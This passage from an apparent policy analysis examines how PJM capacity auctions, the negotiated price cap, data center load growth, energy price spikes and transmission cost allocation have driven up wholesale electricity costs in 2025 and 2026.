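The last three auction prices equal the price cap. According to PJM, the auction for 2027/2028 was the first to miss its target since the current design began in 2007. It fell short by 6,517 MW, and the next one fell short by 6,831 MW. A shortfall leaves PJM with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though it does not make them certain. Under PJM's existing rules, three large shortfalls in a row would trigger an emergency auction. PJM is now revising those rules as it plans a backstop procurement.

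### From the auction to the cost in early 2026

The $28.92 price from the December 2022 auction still applied in the first quarter of 2025, while the $269.92 price from the July 2024 auction applied in the first quarter of 2026. When the new price took effect, the cost of capacity rose from $4.16 per MWh in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, according to Monitoring Analytics.

The auctions no longer take place three years ahead of delivery, because a long dispute over minimum offers for plants with state subsidies delayed several of them. The gap between auction and delivery has since grown from about ten months for 2025/2026 to 23 months for 2028/2029, and PJM expects to return to its usual schedule with the 2030/2031 auction in May 2027. When the gap is short, a high price is set too late for anyone to build a plant for that delivery year. Customers already face prices of $325 or more through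 May 2029.

Dividing the daily cost of capacity by the daily load converts the auction price into dollars per MWh. PJM bought 135,684 MW at $269.92 per MW-day, or $36.6 million a day. Load averaged 98,749 MW in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2.37 million MWh a day. The result is $15.45 per MWh, compared with an actual capacity cost of $17.78.

Part of the gap comes from the higher prices around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory. Including them raises the auction's cost to $14.7 billion a year, or $16.98 per MWh. The market monitor's figure also covers utilities that supply their own capacity. Their customers' electricity is already in the load figure, but their 10,886 MW of capacity is missing from the auction total. Valuing it at $269.92 adds $1.24 and brings the estimate to $18.22, within 3 percent of the actual cost. The remaining difference may reflect how the monitor values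 this self-supplied capacity, or the later auctions in which PJM adjusts its purchases.

### Where the price cap came from

PJM's plans for the next auction would have allowed prices well above $269.92 per megawatt-day. Governor Shapiro's complaint to FERC led to an agreement with PJM in January 2025. The agreement, which FERC approved, kept prices between about $175 and about $325 for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions.

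Monitoring Analytics estimated in *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) that the cap would lower auction revenue by $8.7 billion a year compared with PJM's earlier proposal, assuming 5 percent load growth. The firm supported the cap as consistent with a competitive market but opposed the floor, which has not yet affected prices. It noted that $325 was far above the average of $116.30 in all auctions before 2025/2026.

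The cap has varied because PJM fixed it at $256.75 per megawatt of nameplate capacity and divides that figure by the rating of a new gas turbine. Ratings of 78, 77 and 79 percent produced the three prices in the table. Monitoring Analytics had objected to this method because a lower rating for gas turbines raises the maximum price for every plant.

It also objected to PJM drawing the cap as a flat line across the existing curve, because the price then stays at the cap even when supply slightly exceeds the target. This happened in July 2025, when the price ended at the cap although PJM had secured 139 MW more than it needed.

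FERC later approved an extension. The cap and floor now cover four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The last auction covered would be the one for 2029/2030.

### Does the cap protect customers or deter investment?

PJM has rerun each capped auction with the same offers but no cap or floor. The simulated price was $388.57 for 2026/2027, $529.80 for 2027/2028 and $554.72 for 2028/2029. It was even higher in Dominion's territory for 2027/2028 and in northern Illinois for 2028/2029. Without the cap, the last two auctions would have cost $26.3 billion and $29.7 billion, rather than $16.4 billion each.

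Without the price cap, customers would have paid much more for little extra capacity. In the simulation for 2028/2029, PJM bought 77 MW more at an additional cost of $13.3 billion. In the one for 2027/2028, it bought about 800 MW more, mainly from plants whose offers had exceeded the cap. Supply in both simulations was below 99 percent of the target, so the flat top of PJM's demand curve set the region-wide price. That price therefore reflects PJM's formula for the cost of a new plant more than any owner's offer.

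Existing plants also seem able to stay open without a higher price. Monitoring Analytics estimates that in 2025 an efficient gas plant needed $149.32 per megawatt-day to cover the costs it could avoid by closing, and a wind farm needed $144.88. Both figures are well below the capacity price of $269.92, even before counting any income from selling energy.

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) warns that a cap below the normal curve can reduce investment. The simulations cannot test this because they reuse the offers PJM actually received, which leave out any developer who decided not to build because of the cap. New plants also need high prices in some years to make up for low-price years like 2024/2025. If the cap removes the highest prices but not the lowest, the average may be too low to pay for construction.

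Construction has also become more expensive since the agreement. A new gas plant can now cost as much as $3,000 per kilowatt, up from an estimated $1,100 in 2022, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Between the last two auctions, PJM's estimate of what a new turbine must earn from the capacity market, on top of its other earnings, rose by 35 to 93 percent in nearly every area. The market monitor considered a maximum of $325 generous in early 2025, but it now covers much less of the cost of a new plant.

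Yet a higher price helps only if developers can respond to it. The Brattle Group, the consulting firm that reviews PJM's demand curve, considers rising costs and rapid demand growth good reasons to raise a price cap, but it does not consider temporary shocks or barriers to new plants good reasons. PJM's region currently has both kinds of conditions, including higher costs, slow permits, and scarce equipment.

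The amount of new capacity in the capped auctions fits either side's argument. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied nearly 2,700 MW for 2026/2027, 774 MW for 2027/2028 and 525 MW for 2028/2029. Developers may have found the price too low or been unable to build in time at any price. The cap clearly saved customers money in these auctions with little loss of capacity, but its effect on later supply remains uncertain.

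Lahvis and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a price for only one year is not enough to attract the plants the region needs, especially when investors expect the rules to change again. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy raised a similar concern after the July 2026 auction. She said the system was failing to bring in either new capacity or demand response, and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

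## How much of the capacity cost does the market monitor attribute to data centers?

The last four capacity auctions cost $63.6 billion, and Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of that, or 46.2 percent, to data centers. Only the first of the four affected the cost of power in early 2026. The data center share of that auction's cost works out to about $10.79 per MWh for the quarter, or 18 percent of the $58.75 rise. Both estimates come from comparing actual auctions with hypothetical ones, so they depend on the monitor's assumptions about the hypothetical auctions.

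### How the monitor makes its estimate

The monitor repeats PJM's calculation for a real auction after subtracting data center load from the forecast peak, keeping everything else the same, including the offers. The lower forecast reduces the capacity PJM needs, which shifts the demand curve to the left and lowers the price. The monitor then subtracts the revenue in the rerun from the actual revenue and attributes the difference to data centers.

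For 2026/2027, the actual revenue was $16.12 billion, compared with $8.85 billion in the rerun, a difference of $7.27 billion. Monitoring Analytics describes this as an 82.1 percent increase over the rerun. The difference is 45.1 percent of the actual cost.

The monitor runs two versions of the test. The first removes all data center load, including sites that have operated for years. The second removes only the growth that PJM expects on top of existing data center load, which is already in the forecast because PJM's models start from past load.

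The second version is closer to the cost that a policy change could have avoided. The monitor expects that requiring new data centers to bring their own generation would reduce or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, the American Public Power Association reported, but the effect of embedded load would remain.

The two versions can give similar figures. For the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported $6.5 billion for all data centers and $6.2 billion for those not yet built. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) gives the same results as a 61 percent increase from forecast data centers and only 4 percent from existing ones. Yet existing sites made up almost a quarter of the data center load, and a megawatt of load needs the same capacity whether the site is old or new. The 4 percent is small because it measures the effect of removing existing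 sites once the forecast ones were already gone, when the price had little further to fall.

### Results for each auction

The megawatt figures below come from the monitor's July 2026 presentation. The dollar figures cover all data center load. The 2025/2026 amount is the three-auction total in the monitor's annual report minus the amounts for the other two auctions.

| Delivery year | All data center load, MW | Part above embedded load, MW | Cost attributed to all data centers, $ billion | Total cost, $ billion | Share of total |
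|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 7,927 | 4,654 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 63.5% |
| 2026/2027 | 11,993 | 7,892 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 45.1% |
| 2027/2028 | 17,071 | 13,018 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 39.6% |
| 2028/2029 | 21,470 | 16,436 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 38.2% |
| Total | | | 29.4 | 63.6 | 46.2% |

Data center load nearly tripled over the four auctions, and by 2028/2029 it made up 13 percent of the forecast peak. But the cost the monitor attributes to it fell by a third, partly because the price cap held down the actual cost. The cost without data centers also rose, from $5.4 billion in the first rerun to $10.1 billion in the last.

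Even the $5.4 billion is more than twice the $2.2 billion cost of capacity in the 2024/2025 auction, so data centers cannot account for the whole increase under the monitor's method. Monitoring Analytics acknowledges that "not all of the increase in capacity market costs" came from data centers.

### Why other reports give different totals

Each new auction changes the total, and some reports leave out the oldest auction or use the other version of the test.

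| Total | Auctions covered | Load removed |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion | 2025/2026 and 2026/2027 | All data centers |
| $13.8 billion | 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 | All data centers |
| $21.3 billion | 2025/2026 to 2027/2028 | Above embedded load only |
| $23.1 billion | 2025/2026 to 2027/2028 | All data centers |
| $29.4 billion | 2025/2026 to 2028/2029 | All data centers |

Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) includes the $23.1 billion figure and correctly compares it with a total of $47.2 billion for the three auctions. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association confused the two numbers and, in a headline, blamed forecasts of unbuilt data centers for $47 billion, the cost of all the capacity.

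In May, Bloomberg reported that data center load in the last two auctions had increased customers' bills by $13.8 billion. But the first delivery year those auctions covered did not begin until June 2026, so none of that amount was in the first-quarter price.

### The cost per megawatt-hour

Monitoring Analytics estimates that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026 without the effect of data centers on capacity prices, compared with an actual cost of $114.50. The difference of $11.11 is a 10.7 percent increase over $103.40. The monitor describes it as a 9.7 percent increase, but that figure is the difference as a share of the actual cost. For January through July, the difference was $10.48, or 9.0 percent of the $116.53 total.

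The monitor attributes $9.33 billion of the cost of the 2025/2026 capacity auction to data centers. Spread evenly over the delivery year, this is $25.6 million a day, or $2.30 billion for the 90 days of the first quarter. Customers used 213.2 million MWh in that quarter, so the cost attributed to data centers was about $10.79 per MWh.

This method produces figures close to those the monitor published for longer periods. With the 2026/2027 auction applied from June, it gives $11.02 for the first half of the year, compared with the monitor's $11.11, and $10.43 for the first seven months, compared with $10.48.

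The $10.79 is about 61 percent of the capacity cost in the quarter and 8 percent of the total cost of power. Through capacity costs, data centers account for 12 to 18 percent of the $58.75 rise, depending on how much they added to those costs in early 2025. The 18 percent figure assumes they added nothing. If they caused all of the capacity cost at that time, which was $3.57 per MWh, they would still account for $7.22 of the rise, or 12 percent.

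Removing only the load above the embedded amount gives a result within that range. The monitor's estimate for that version of the 2025/2026 test was about $7.7 billion, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. That is roughly $8.95 per MWh, or 15 percent of the rise.

None of these figures include higher energy or transmission costs, though Joseph Bowring told Utility Dive that data centers have raised both.

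### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

The simplified market from the previous section shows how the effects of two causes overlap. It has a target of 100,000 MW, a maximum price of $400 per megawatt-day and 103,750 MW on offer. Suppose 2,000 MW of plants retire and new data centers raise the target by 2,000 MW.

| What changes | Price, $ per MW-day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Data centers only | 190 |
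| Retirements only | 189 |
| Both | 340 |

The price rises by $240 when both changes happen. Removing the data centers lowers it by $151, and removing the retirements instead lowers it by $150. A test like the monitor's would therefore attribute about 63 percent of the rise to each, or 125 percent in all. Adding each change separately to the original market accounts for too little of the rise, because the two increases total only $179.

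One way to divide the rise exactly among its causes is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could occur. Here it assigns about $120 to each cause. But if regulators want to know how much lower the price would have been without data centers, which is the monitor's question, the right figure is $151.

The same thing happens with the real 2025/2026 auction, where three estimated reductions add up to almost 160 percent. Removing data centers lowers the auction's cost by about 63 percent. PJM's managers estimated that keeping the plants that had retired or stayed out would have lowered the price from $270 to around $100, which is also about 63 percent. The monitor estimated that undoing the new rules for rating plants would have lowered revenue by a third.

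In a report on the same auction, the monitor also measured the combined effect of three other causes: capacity that owners kept out under an exemption, two plants that PJM excluded although it was paying them to stay open, and the use of summer ratings for gas plants (Monitoring Analytics, 2024).

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, attributes about half of the increase in capacity prices between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions to load growth, mostly from data centers, and the other half to rule changes, retirements and other causes. Half of the $14.21 per MWh increase in capacity costs is about $7.10, or 12 percent of the total rise in early 2026.

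E3's estimate is lower partly because it covers only growth between two auctions, while the monitor removes every data center, including those PJM had already counted in the earlier auction. The monitor's figure equals about three quarters of the increase in auction cost from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, but it was not meant as a share of that increase.

Holding the offers fixed adds another uncertainty. Without data centers, years of lower prices might have led more owners to close their plants, and the smaller supply would have pushed the price back up. According to RTO Insider, the monitor acknowledges that supply might eventually have become tight anyway, but thinks this would have happened slowly enough to give the market more time to respond. Fixed offers are a reasonable assumption for the 2025/2026 auction, since few owners could have changed their plans in the months before it,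 but they are less realistic over several years without data center growth.

### How the price limits reduce the estimate

From 2026/2027 on, the price cap reduces the measured effect of data centers. If demand would have pushed the price to $530 but the cap stops it at $333, the monitor can count only the increase up to $333. Monitoring Analytics notes that the effect on the first two capped auctions would have been larger without the agreement that set the cap.

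Subtracting the costs in the monitor's reruns from what the auctions would have cost without a cap gives a rough estimate of the uncapped cost attributable to data centers. For the three capped auctions, the attributed cost would rise from $7.3 billion, $6.5 billion and $6.3 billion to about $10.4 billion, $16.4 billion and $19.6 billion. Without a cap, the cost would grow along with data center load, as one would expect.

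The price floor probably lowers the estimates too. For 2028/2029, PJM needed about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak load. Removing 21,470 MW of data centers would lower the target by around 20,200 MW and turn a shortfall of 6,831 MW into a surplus of more than 13,000 MW. Supply would then be nearly 10 percent above the new target, and the price on the ordinary demand curve falls to zero at 6 percent above target.

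The price floor seems to have kept prices up in the monitor's reruns of the three capped auctions. Dividing the revenue in those reruns by the capacity PJM actually bought gives about $181, $201 and $200 per megawatt-day, not far above the floor of about $175. The same calculation gives only $108 for 2025/2026, which had no floor, even though the monitor removed far fewer megawatts in that rerun.

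This may also explain why the two versions of the test give nearly the same result. Subtracting the amounts for the other two auctions from the $21.3 billion total for load above the embedded amount leaves about $7.4 billion for 2026/2027, which matches the $7.3 billion for all data centers, allowing for rounding. If removing 7,892 MW had already brought the price down to the floor, removing another 4,101 MW could not lower it further.

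The first-quarter estimate of $10.79 does not have this problem, because the 2025/2026 auction took place before the agreement.

### How much falls on other customers?

The monitor's totals measure the increase in what all buyers pay, including data centers. For 2028/2029, data centers account for about 13 percent of the forecast peak. If they paid that share of the $16.4 billion, or about $2.1 billion, other customers would pay $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion in the rerun. That increase of about $4.2 billion is two thirds of the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers.

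Self-supply and separate contracts also limit how much of the cost reaches customers. PJM (2025) included this caveat with the December 2025 results and, according to Power Magazine, repeated it for the July 2026 auction. A utility that owns enough plants both pays and receives the high price, so its customers may gain or lose little overall. The $29.4 billion is best understood as the added value of the capacity sold at auction prices.

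### PJM's response

PJM agrees with the market monitor that data centers are a major reason for the tight market. Its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the missed reserve target to "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and problems in global supply chains.

PJM's formal reply to the monitor, published in October 2024, covers other subjects. It came out almost eight months before the monitor released its data center reruns of the same auction. The closest thing to a competing estimate is the managers' breakdown of the lost surplus, in which the higher load forecast accounted for only 23 percent of the decline.

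PJM's 23 percent is consistent with the monitor's 63.5 percent because PJM measured the change in megawatts since the previous auction, while the monitor measured the dollar effect of all data centers, old and new.

The two organizations disagree more about what a high price means. PJM's spokesman told Marshall that the markets "are functioning correctly." On this view, a high auction price encourages investors to build and customers to use less.

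Monitoring Analytics argues that the shortage results partly from the decision to connect large data centers before there is capacity to serve them. It considers that decision a matter for regulators, because "PJM markets are not laissez faire markets." In his interview with Utility Dive, Bowring accused PJM of acting "like it's business as usual." He wants data centers that cannot bring their own generation to buy capacity in a separate auction. But the monitor expects capacity to become more expensive for other customers too, since new supply costs more than old.

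Both sides could accept the same rerun and still disagree about this, because a price can accurately reflect the demand that PJM put into the auction even if PJM should have handled part of that demand separately. The monitor's estimate shows how much that choice affects the cost, but not who should bear it.

### Did PJM's own model cost customers $12 billion?

The research firm SemiAnalysis places more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, report that the firm spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserves. They conclude that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 3.8 gigawatts, as much as eight large gas plants could supply.

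They give two reasons. Gas turbines work better in cold, dense air, but they say PJM's method does not credit plants for this winter improvement. They also argue that plants have become less likely to fail in winter since Storm Elliott, partly because federal rules required owners to protect their equipment.

SemiAnalysis then applied its corrected figures to PJM's supply and demand curves. It found savings of $6.7 billion for 2025/2026, with just 14 MW less capacity purchased, and $4.9 billion for 2026/2027, with about 800 MW less. The total is $11.6 billion, which the firm rounds to $12 billion.

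SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the result because it sells clients an energy model that includes its live reconstruction of PJM's model. It shares its detailed method only with subscribers, which makes the claim harder for outsiders to check.

The size of the estimate is plausible, though. The 2025/2026 saving would be 46 percent of the auction's cost, which is consistent with the 63 percent price reduction that PJM's managers estimated for a somewhat larger addition of plants. It is much less certain that those 3,800 MW would be available in a severe winter, when a reserve that seems wasteful in mild years may be needed.

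The monitor agrees with part of the criticism. Its 2024 report had already tested the use of summer ratings for gas plants. The monitor would replace PJM's current method with one that rates each plant separately, matches supply and demand hour by hour, and pays plants for their actual performance.

Boswall and colleagues present PJM's auction design and modeling as the main cause of higher household bills. Their calculation cannot rule out a large role for data centers, because it also removes one cause and leaves the rest in place. Undercounting supply by 3,800 MW raises the price much less in a market with plenty to spare, and data centers likewise raise the price less if PJM counts more supply.

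The firm's explanation is also weaker for the latest auction. By its figures, the missing 3,800 MW would cover only 56 percent of the 6,800 MW that PJM plans to buy in its backstop procurement, an amount based on the July 2026 shortfall. Adding the missing capacity to that auction would still leave supply about 2 percent below the target, and at that level the demand curve keeps the price at its maximum. Removing all data center load would eliminate the shortfall.

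### What "not competitive" and "not reversible" mean

The monitor found that the capacity auctions were "not competitive," a term that covers more than price-fixing in its reports. The monitor separately evaluates a market's structure, the behavior of the companies in it, and the resulting prices, and it also judges whether the rules encourage competition.

Monitoring Analytics judged the structure of the capacity market uncompetitive because the market fails the market power test. It also judged behavior in the 2026/2027 auction uncompetitive, pointing to offers in which owners based their price on the risk of future penalties. PJM's rules allowed these offers.

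The monitor's explanation of the prices has varied. In the March 2026 annual report, it cited flaws in how PJM rates plants, including how it rates the winter performance of conventional plants. In the May press release, Bowring mainly blamed forecast data center demand. The explanations are compatible, since either a higher capacity target or lower plant ratings can create a shortage. But high demand by itself does not make a market uncompetitive in the usual economic sense. Bowring's conclusion also depends on the monitor's view that PJM should not make other customers compete for capacity with data centers that the region cannot yet supply.

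"Not reversible" refers to money already committed in auctions. PJM does not lower the price afterward if a data center opens late or not at all. When the monitor wrote its annual report, customers faced these costs through May 2028, and the July 2026 auction has since extended them to May 2029.

P3 (2026), a trade group for power plant owners in PJM, points out that PJM holds smaller incremental auctions between the main auction and the delivery year. If the load forecast has fallen, PJM can use them to avoid paying for capacity that customers no longer need. If the region is short of capacity, suppliers can offer more, and they offered 6,612 MW in the third incremental auction for 2024/2025.

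Incremental auctions can limit the cost of a mistaken forecast, but they do not change the original price of the capacity that PJM keeps. They may also provide little relief for 2028/2029, because PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its target. A lower forecast would have to reduce the target by more than that amount before PJM had any extra capacity to sell back.

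## Do data centers also raise energy and transmission costs?

The market monitor's estimate of data center costs excludes transmission and energy, and energy accounted for 73 percent of the rise in early 2026. In its annual report, the monitor predicted that data centers would bring other customers "higher transmission costs, higher energy market prices and higher capacity market prices," Utility Dive reported. Their effect on energy prices is harder to estimate than their effect on capacity prices. The monitor can rerun a single capacity auction with less load, but energy prices, and the effect of an extra megawatt on them, vary by the minute and by location.

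### Why the same load costs more in a cold snap

The hypothetical region below has 140,000 MW of power plants. Gas costs $4 per MMBtu on a mild day and $20 in a cold snap. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates cost ranges for US plants in 2025. The plant costs used here fall within those ranges.

| Plants, cheapest first | Capacity, MW | Running total, MW | Mild day, $ per MWh | Cold snap, $ per MWh |
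|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, wind and hydro | 45,000 | 45,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Coal | 25,000 | 70,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Newest gas | 25,000 | 95,000 | 28 | 140 |
| Typical gas | 20,000 | 115,000 | 32 | 160 |
| Older gas | 15,000 | 130,000 | 44 | 220 |
| Oil | 10,000 | 140,000 | 350 | 350 |

Suppose data centers draw a steady 3,000 MW. On the mild day, they raise load from 93,000 MW to 96,000 MW, and the price rises from $28 to $32. In the cold snap, they raise load from 128,000 MW to 131,000 MW, so PJM needs oil plants and the price rises from $220 to $350. The higher price costs other customers $372,000 an hour on the mild day and $16.6 million an hour in the cold snap, about 45 times as much.

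Cold weather does not always have this effect. If load in the cold snap were 117,000 MW without the data centers and 120,000 MW with them, older gas plants would set the price at $220 either way. Power would cost about seven times as much as on the mild day, but data centers would have added nothing to the price. They would also add nothing if 3,000 MW of the older gas plants broke down when load was 131,000 MW, because the region would need oil with or without them. Real markets have many more offers and smaller steps, but the effect of added load is similarly uneven.

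The example also shows why the monitor's breakdown of the energy price cannot establish whether data centers raised it. The breakdown lists the increase under fuel when data centers push the region from gas to oil, and under transmission penalties when they overload a line. Fuel and transmission penalties were the two largest parts of the increase in early 2026, and either could include some effect of data centers.

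### Load rose 3 percent and the price rose 68 percent

PJM's average load rose 3.1 percent in the first quarter, from 95,801 MW to 98,749 MW, while the average real-time energy price rose 67.8 percent. These averages don't show whether the extra load had little effect on the price or raised it sharply.

Load and price often move separately. Monitoring Analytics (2026) listed peak hours from past years in a March presentation. In December 2022, the month of Winter Storm Elliott, load was about 131,500 MW and the price was $2,012 per MWh. In January 2024, load was less than 1 percent lower, at 130,300 MW, but the price was $104 per MWh.

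The monthly prices are more informative than the quarterly figure. According to PJM, the energy price in February was $93, up from $49 a year earlier, while the March price was $46, up from $42. Data centers draw a fairly constant amount of power, and most of the sites running in February were also running in March, so their growth over the year cannot by itself explain why prices rose by $44 in one month and $4 in the next. The weather changed, and average load fell by about 16 percent between the two months. But the steady load of data centers could still have added much more to prices in February than in March, as in the cold snap above.

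The 3.1 percent is also a poor measure of data center growth. It combines every customer's use, so cold weather can inflate it, and lower use elsewhere can hide the demand from new data centers. It also leaves out data centers already running in early 2025, which affect the price in both years.

To test this properly, researchers would rerun the energy market for each hour without data center load, keeping the actual weather and plant breakdowns. They would need data on how much power each site drew and where, because a megawatt in Northern Virginia loads different lines from a megawatt in Ohio. Holding gas prices fixed could understate the effect, since without data centers, power plants would have burned less gas during the storm and gas might have been cheaper. To explain the year-over-year increase, researchers would have to do this for both quarters.

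### What the models find

In the October 2026 revision of their Dallas Fed paper, Kay and colleagues estimate that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale energy prices by 15.0 percent in northern Virginia and 6.9 percent nationally. Their model covers 23 US regional markets that trade power until the lines between them are full, which spreads the effect to regions with few data centers. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent by 2028.

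The first version, from March, explains the basic method. Kay and colleagues estimated the hourly running cost and availability of thousands of coal, gas and oil units, then found the cheapest way to meet load with and without data centers. They knew each data center's location but not its actual power use. About a third of the sites had not reported their capacity, so the researchers estimated it. They then tried several assumptions about how much of their capacity the data centers used.

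The estimates depend heavily on those assumptions. In the March version, the estimated effect for the region that includes Northern Virginia ranged from $2.70 to $8.43 per MWh, with about $5 in the middle scenarios. That version also held trade between regions at its actual level, so local plants had to supply every extra megawatt. The revision removes that restriction, so its percentages are the better guide.

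In the March results, data centers raised generation costs by a smaller percentage in summer and winter, when weather is most extreme, than in spring and fall. Kay and colleagues think this is because many plants close for maintenance when the weather is mild, leaving fewer cheap plants to meet the extra load. In dollars, however, the largest price effect came in the summer of 2022, when gas was expensive.

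The March model is less suited to analyzing a few days of extreme prices. It based gas prices on a national benchmark with a monthly adjustment for each state, which smooths out local spikes such as those during a winter storm. It also left out congestion within each region and the cost of starting power plants. Modeled output correlated better with actual output for whole years (0.86) than for individual hours (0.63).

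There is still no sound estimate of how much data centers added to PJM's energy price in early 2026, but the Dallas Fed percentages can give a rough sense of scale. If data centers had raised the price by 15.0 percent in both years, they would account for $6.81 of the $52.20 price in early 2025 and $11.42 of the $87.57 price in early 2026. The difference, $4.61, is 13 percent of the $35.37 increase. If they had raised it by 6.9 percent, the difference would be $2.28, or 6 percent of the increase. Both estimates would be too low if the effect grew over the year or was unusually large during the storm. The 13 percent figure could also be too high, because it applies northern Virginia's percentage to all of PJM.

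Kay and colleagues also find that roughly half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that would have run anyway. In the cold snap above, a nuclear plant with running costs of $10 earns another $130 per MWh because data centers made oil plants necessary.

Aurora Energy Research estimated in January 2025 that power prices in Dominion's territory would be 30 percent higher in 2035 if demand additions exceeded expectations by half. The market monitor has examined a scenario with 20 gigawatts of new data centers, according to Latitude Media. That scenario would add "billions more in actual energy costs" on top of capacity costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025).

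*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) tests a 2030 data center scenario for Texas against the weather of five different years, which keeps one storm from determining the result. It finds that data center growth affects household costs more through wholesale prices than through the cost of reinforcing the grid. The balance could be different in PJM because Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's.

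### Congestion in Northern Virginia

Any effect of data centers on energy prices should be easiest to find in Northern Virginia, where they are clustered. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study for the state legislature, attributes the cluster to fiber-optic networks, cheap and reliable power, available land, nearby customers and a state tax incentive. *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), an analysis by EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, reports that annual electricity sales to the state's commercial customers rose by nearly 30 million MWh between 2019 and 2025, largely because of data centers. That increase equals about 3,400 MW of constant demand.

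Suppose the lines into an area can carry 5,000 MW of power that costs $35, and plants inside the area cost $90 to run. Local load is 4,900 MW, so everyone pays $35. A new data center that draws 300 MW raises local load to 5,200 MW. The lines are now full, local plants must supply the last 200 MW, and the price for the whole area rises to $90. Customers outside the area still pay $35. A steady load also keeps the lines busy at night, when they would normally have spare capacity.

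In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Data Centers and Electricity Prices in PJM*, Stone (2026) looked for this effect in hourly prices from January 2019 through March 2026. Stone mapped 932 data centers onto PJM's transmission network and compared price changes near them with price changes elsewhere (a difference-in-differences design). Places near data centers developed a lasting congestion premium and had more price spikes.

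The design rules out causes that affect all of PJM equally, such as a general rise in gas prices, but not other local changes, such as a line out of service for construction. Stone also puts data center capacity within a twenty-mile radius in Loudoun County at more than 89,000 MW. That cannot be the power the data centers use, because it is close to the average load of the entire PJM region. The evidence that congestion is worse near data centers is therefore stronger than any estimate that depends on their size.

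Grid operations provide similar evidence. On May 26, 2026, flows on 230-kilovolt lines in the part of Northern Virginia known as Data Center Alley exceeded the limits in PJM's software for several hours, according to Monitoring Analytics. Across PJM, violations of these limits on 230-kilovolt lines rose from 2,312 in the first half of 2025 to 6,403 in the first half of 2026. PJM had lowered the limits in 74 percent of the 2026 cases, so flows did not exceed the line's full rating in every case.

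Congestion has also risen outside the winter. MyChesCo reported that congestion cost $3.54 billion across PJM in the first half of 2026, up from $1.26 billion a year earlier. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about $1.5 billion for April through June, twice the amount in the same months of 2025. Winter Storm Fern cannot explain that increase. Data centers, power line maintenance and PJM's use of penalty prices may each explain part of it, but the regional total does not separate their effects.

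### How PJM plans and pays for new lines

New transmission lines can relieve congestion, but customers pay for them. Transmission costs have so far had little effect on the wholesale price, accounting for less than 2 percent of the rise in early 2026.

Transmission costs appear slowly because a line takes years to build and its owner recovers the cost over decades. The process usually starts when a utility tells PJM about a large customer. PJM adds the customer to its load forecast, simulates the future grid and looks for lines that would overload. Its board then approves "baseline projects" to prevent the overloads. Utilities also plan their own "supplemental projects" for local needs, such as connecting a data center. PJM checks that these do not harm the wider grid, but it does not approve them.

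The type of project determines who pays. For the largest baseline lines, including those at 500 kilovolts, PJM divides half of the cost among all its utilities according to their peak load. It assigns the other half to the areas that benefit most, based on a model of power flows. If a line in Virginia costs $1 billion, a New Jersey utility with 4 percent of PJM's peak load pays $20 million of the first half, even if its customers never use the line. For smaller baseline lines, PJM generally assigns the full cost using the power flow model. Customers in the local utility's area pay for supplemental projects.

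IEEFA, a research institute that often criticizes utilities' investment plans, argues that customers across PJM are subsidizing new lines for Northern Virginia's data centers. This is possible because PJM spreads half the cost of the lines across the region. But the size of the subsidy can't be determined from the price of a line, because data centers pay transmission charges too. PJM (2026) warns that the project costs in its state reports do not indicate how it allocates those costs.

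Transmission made up about 22 percent of the $67.04 billion cost of wholesale power in 2025, or nearly $15 billion. From January through July 2026, it cost $9.43 billion, $716 million more than in the same months of 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Charges for the general use of each utility's lines rose by $767 million, while a separate charge that pays for grid expansion projects fell by $50 million. Monitoring Analytics does not divide either charge between data centers and other causes, such as the replacement of old equipment.

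### Do data centers cover the cost of their lines?

New load can lower other customers' transmission rates if it pays more than it adds in costs. Suppose a utility's lines cost $1 billion a year and its customers have a peak load of 10,000 MW, so the cost is $100,000 per megawatt. A group of data centers then adds 2,000 MW of peak load and requires new lines that cost $150 million a year. The total rises to $1.15 billion, but the utility spreads it over 12,000 MW, so the cost per megawatt falls to about $95,800. If the new lines instead cost $300 million a year, the cost per megawatt rises to about $108,300.

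The result also depends on how many of the planned data centers open. If only 1,000 MW open after the utility has built the $150 million lines, everyone pays about $104,500 per megawatt. To reduce this risk, regulators in Ohio and Oregon approved rules that make data centers pay for a minimum share of the electricity they said they would need, even if they use less, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group. These rules protect customers of the local utility better than customers elsewhere in PJM, because a state does not control how PJM divides the cost of regional lines.

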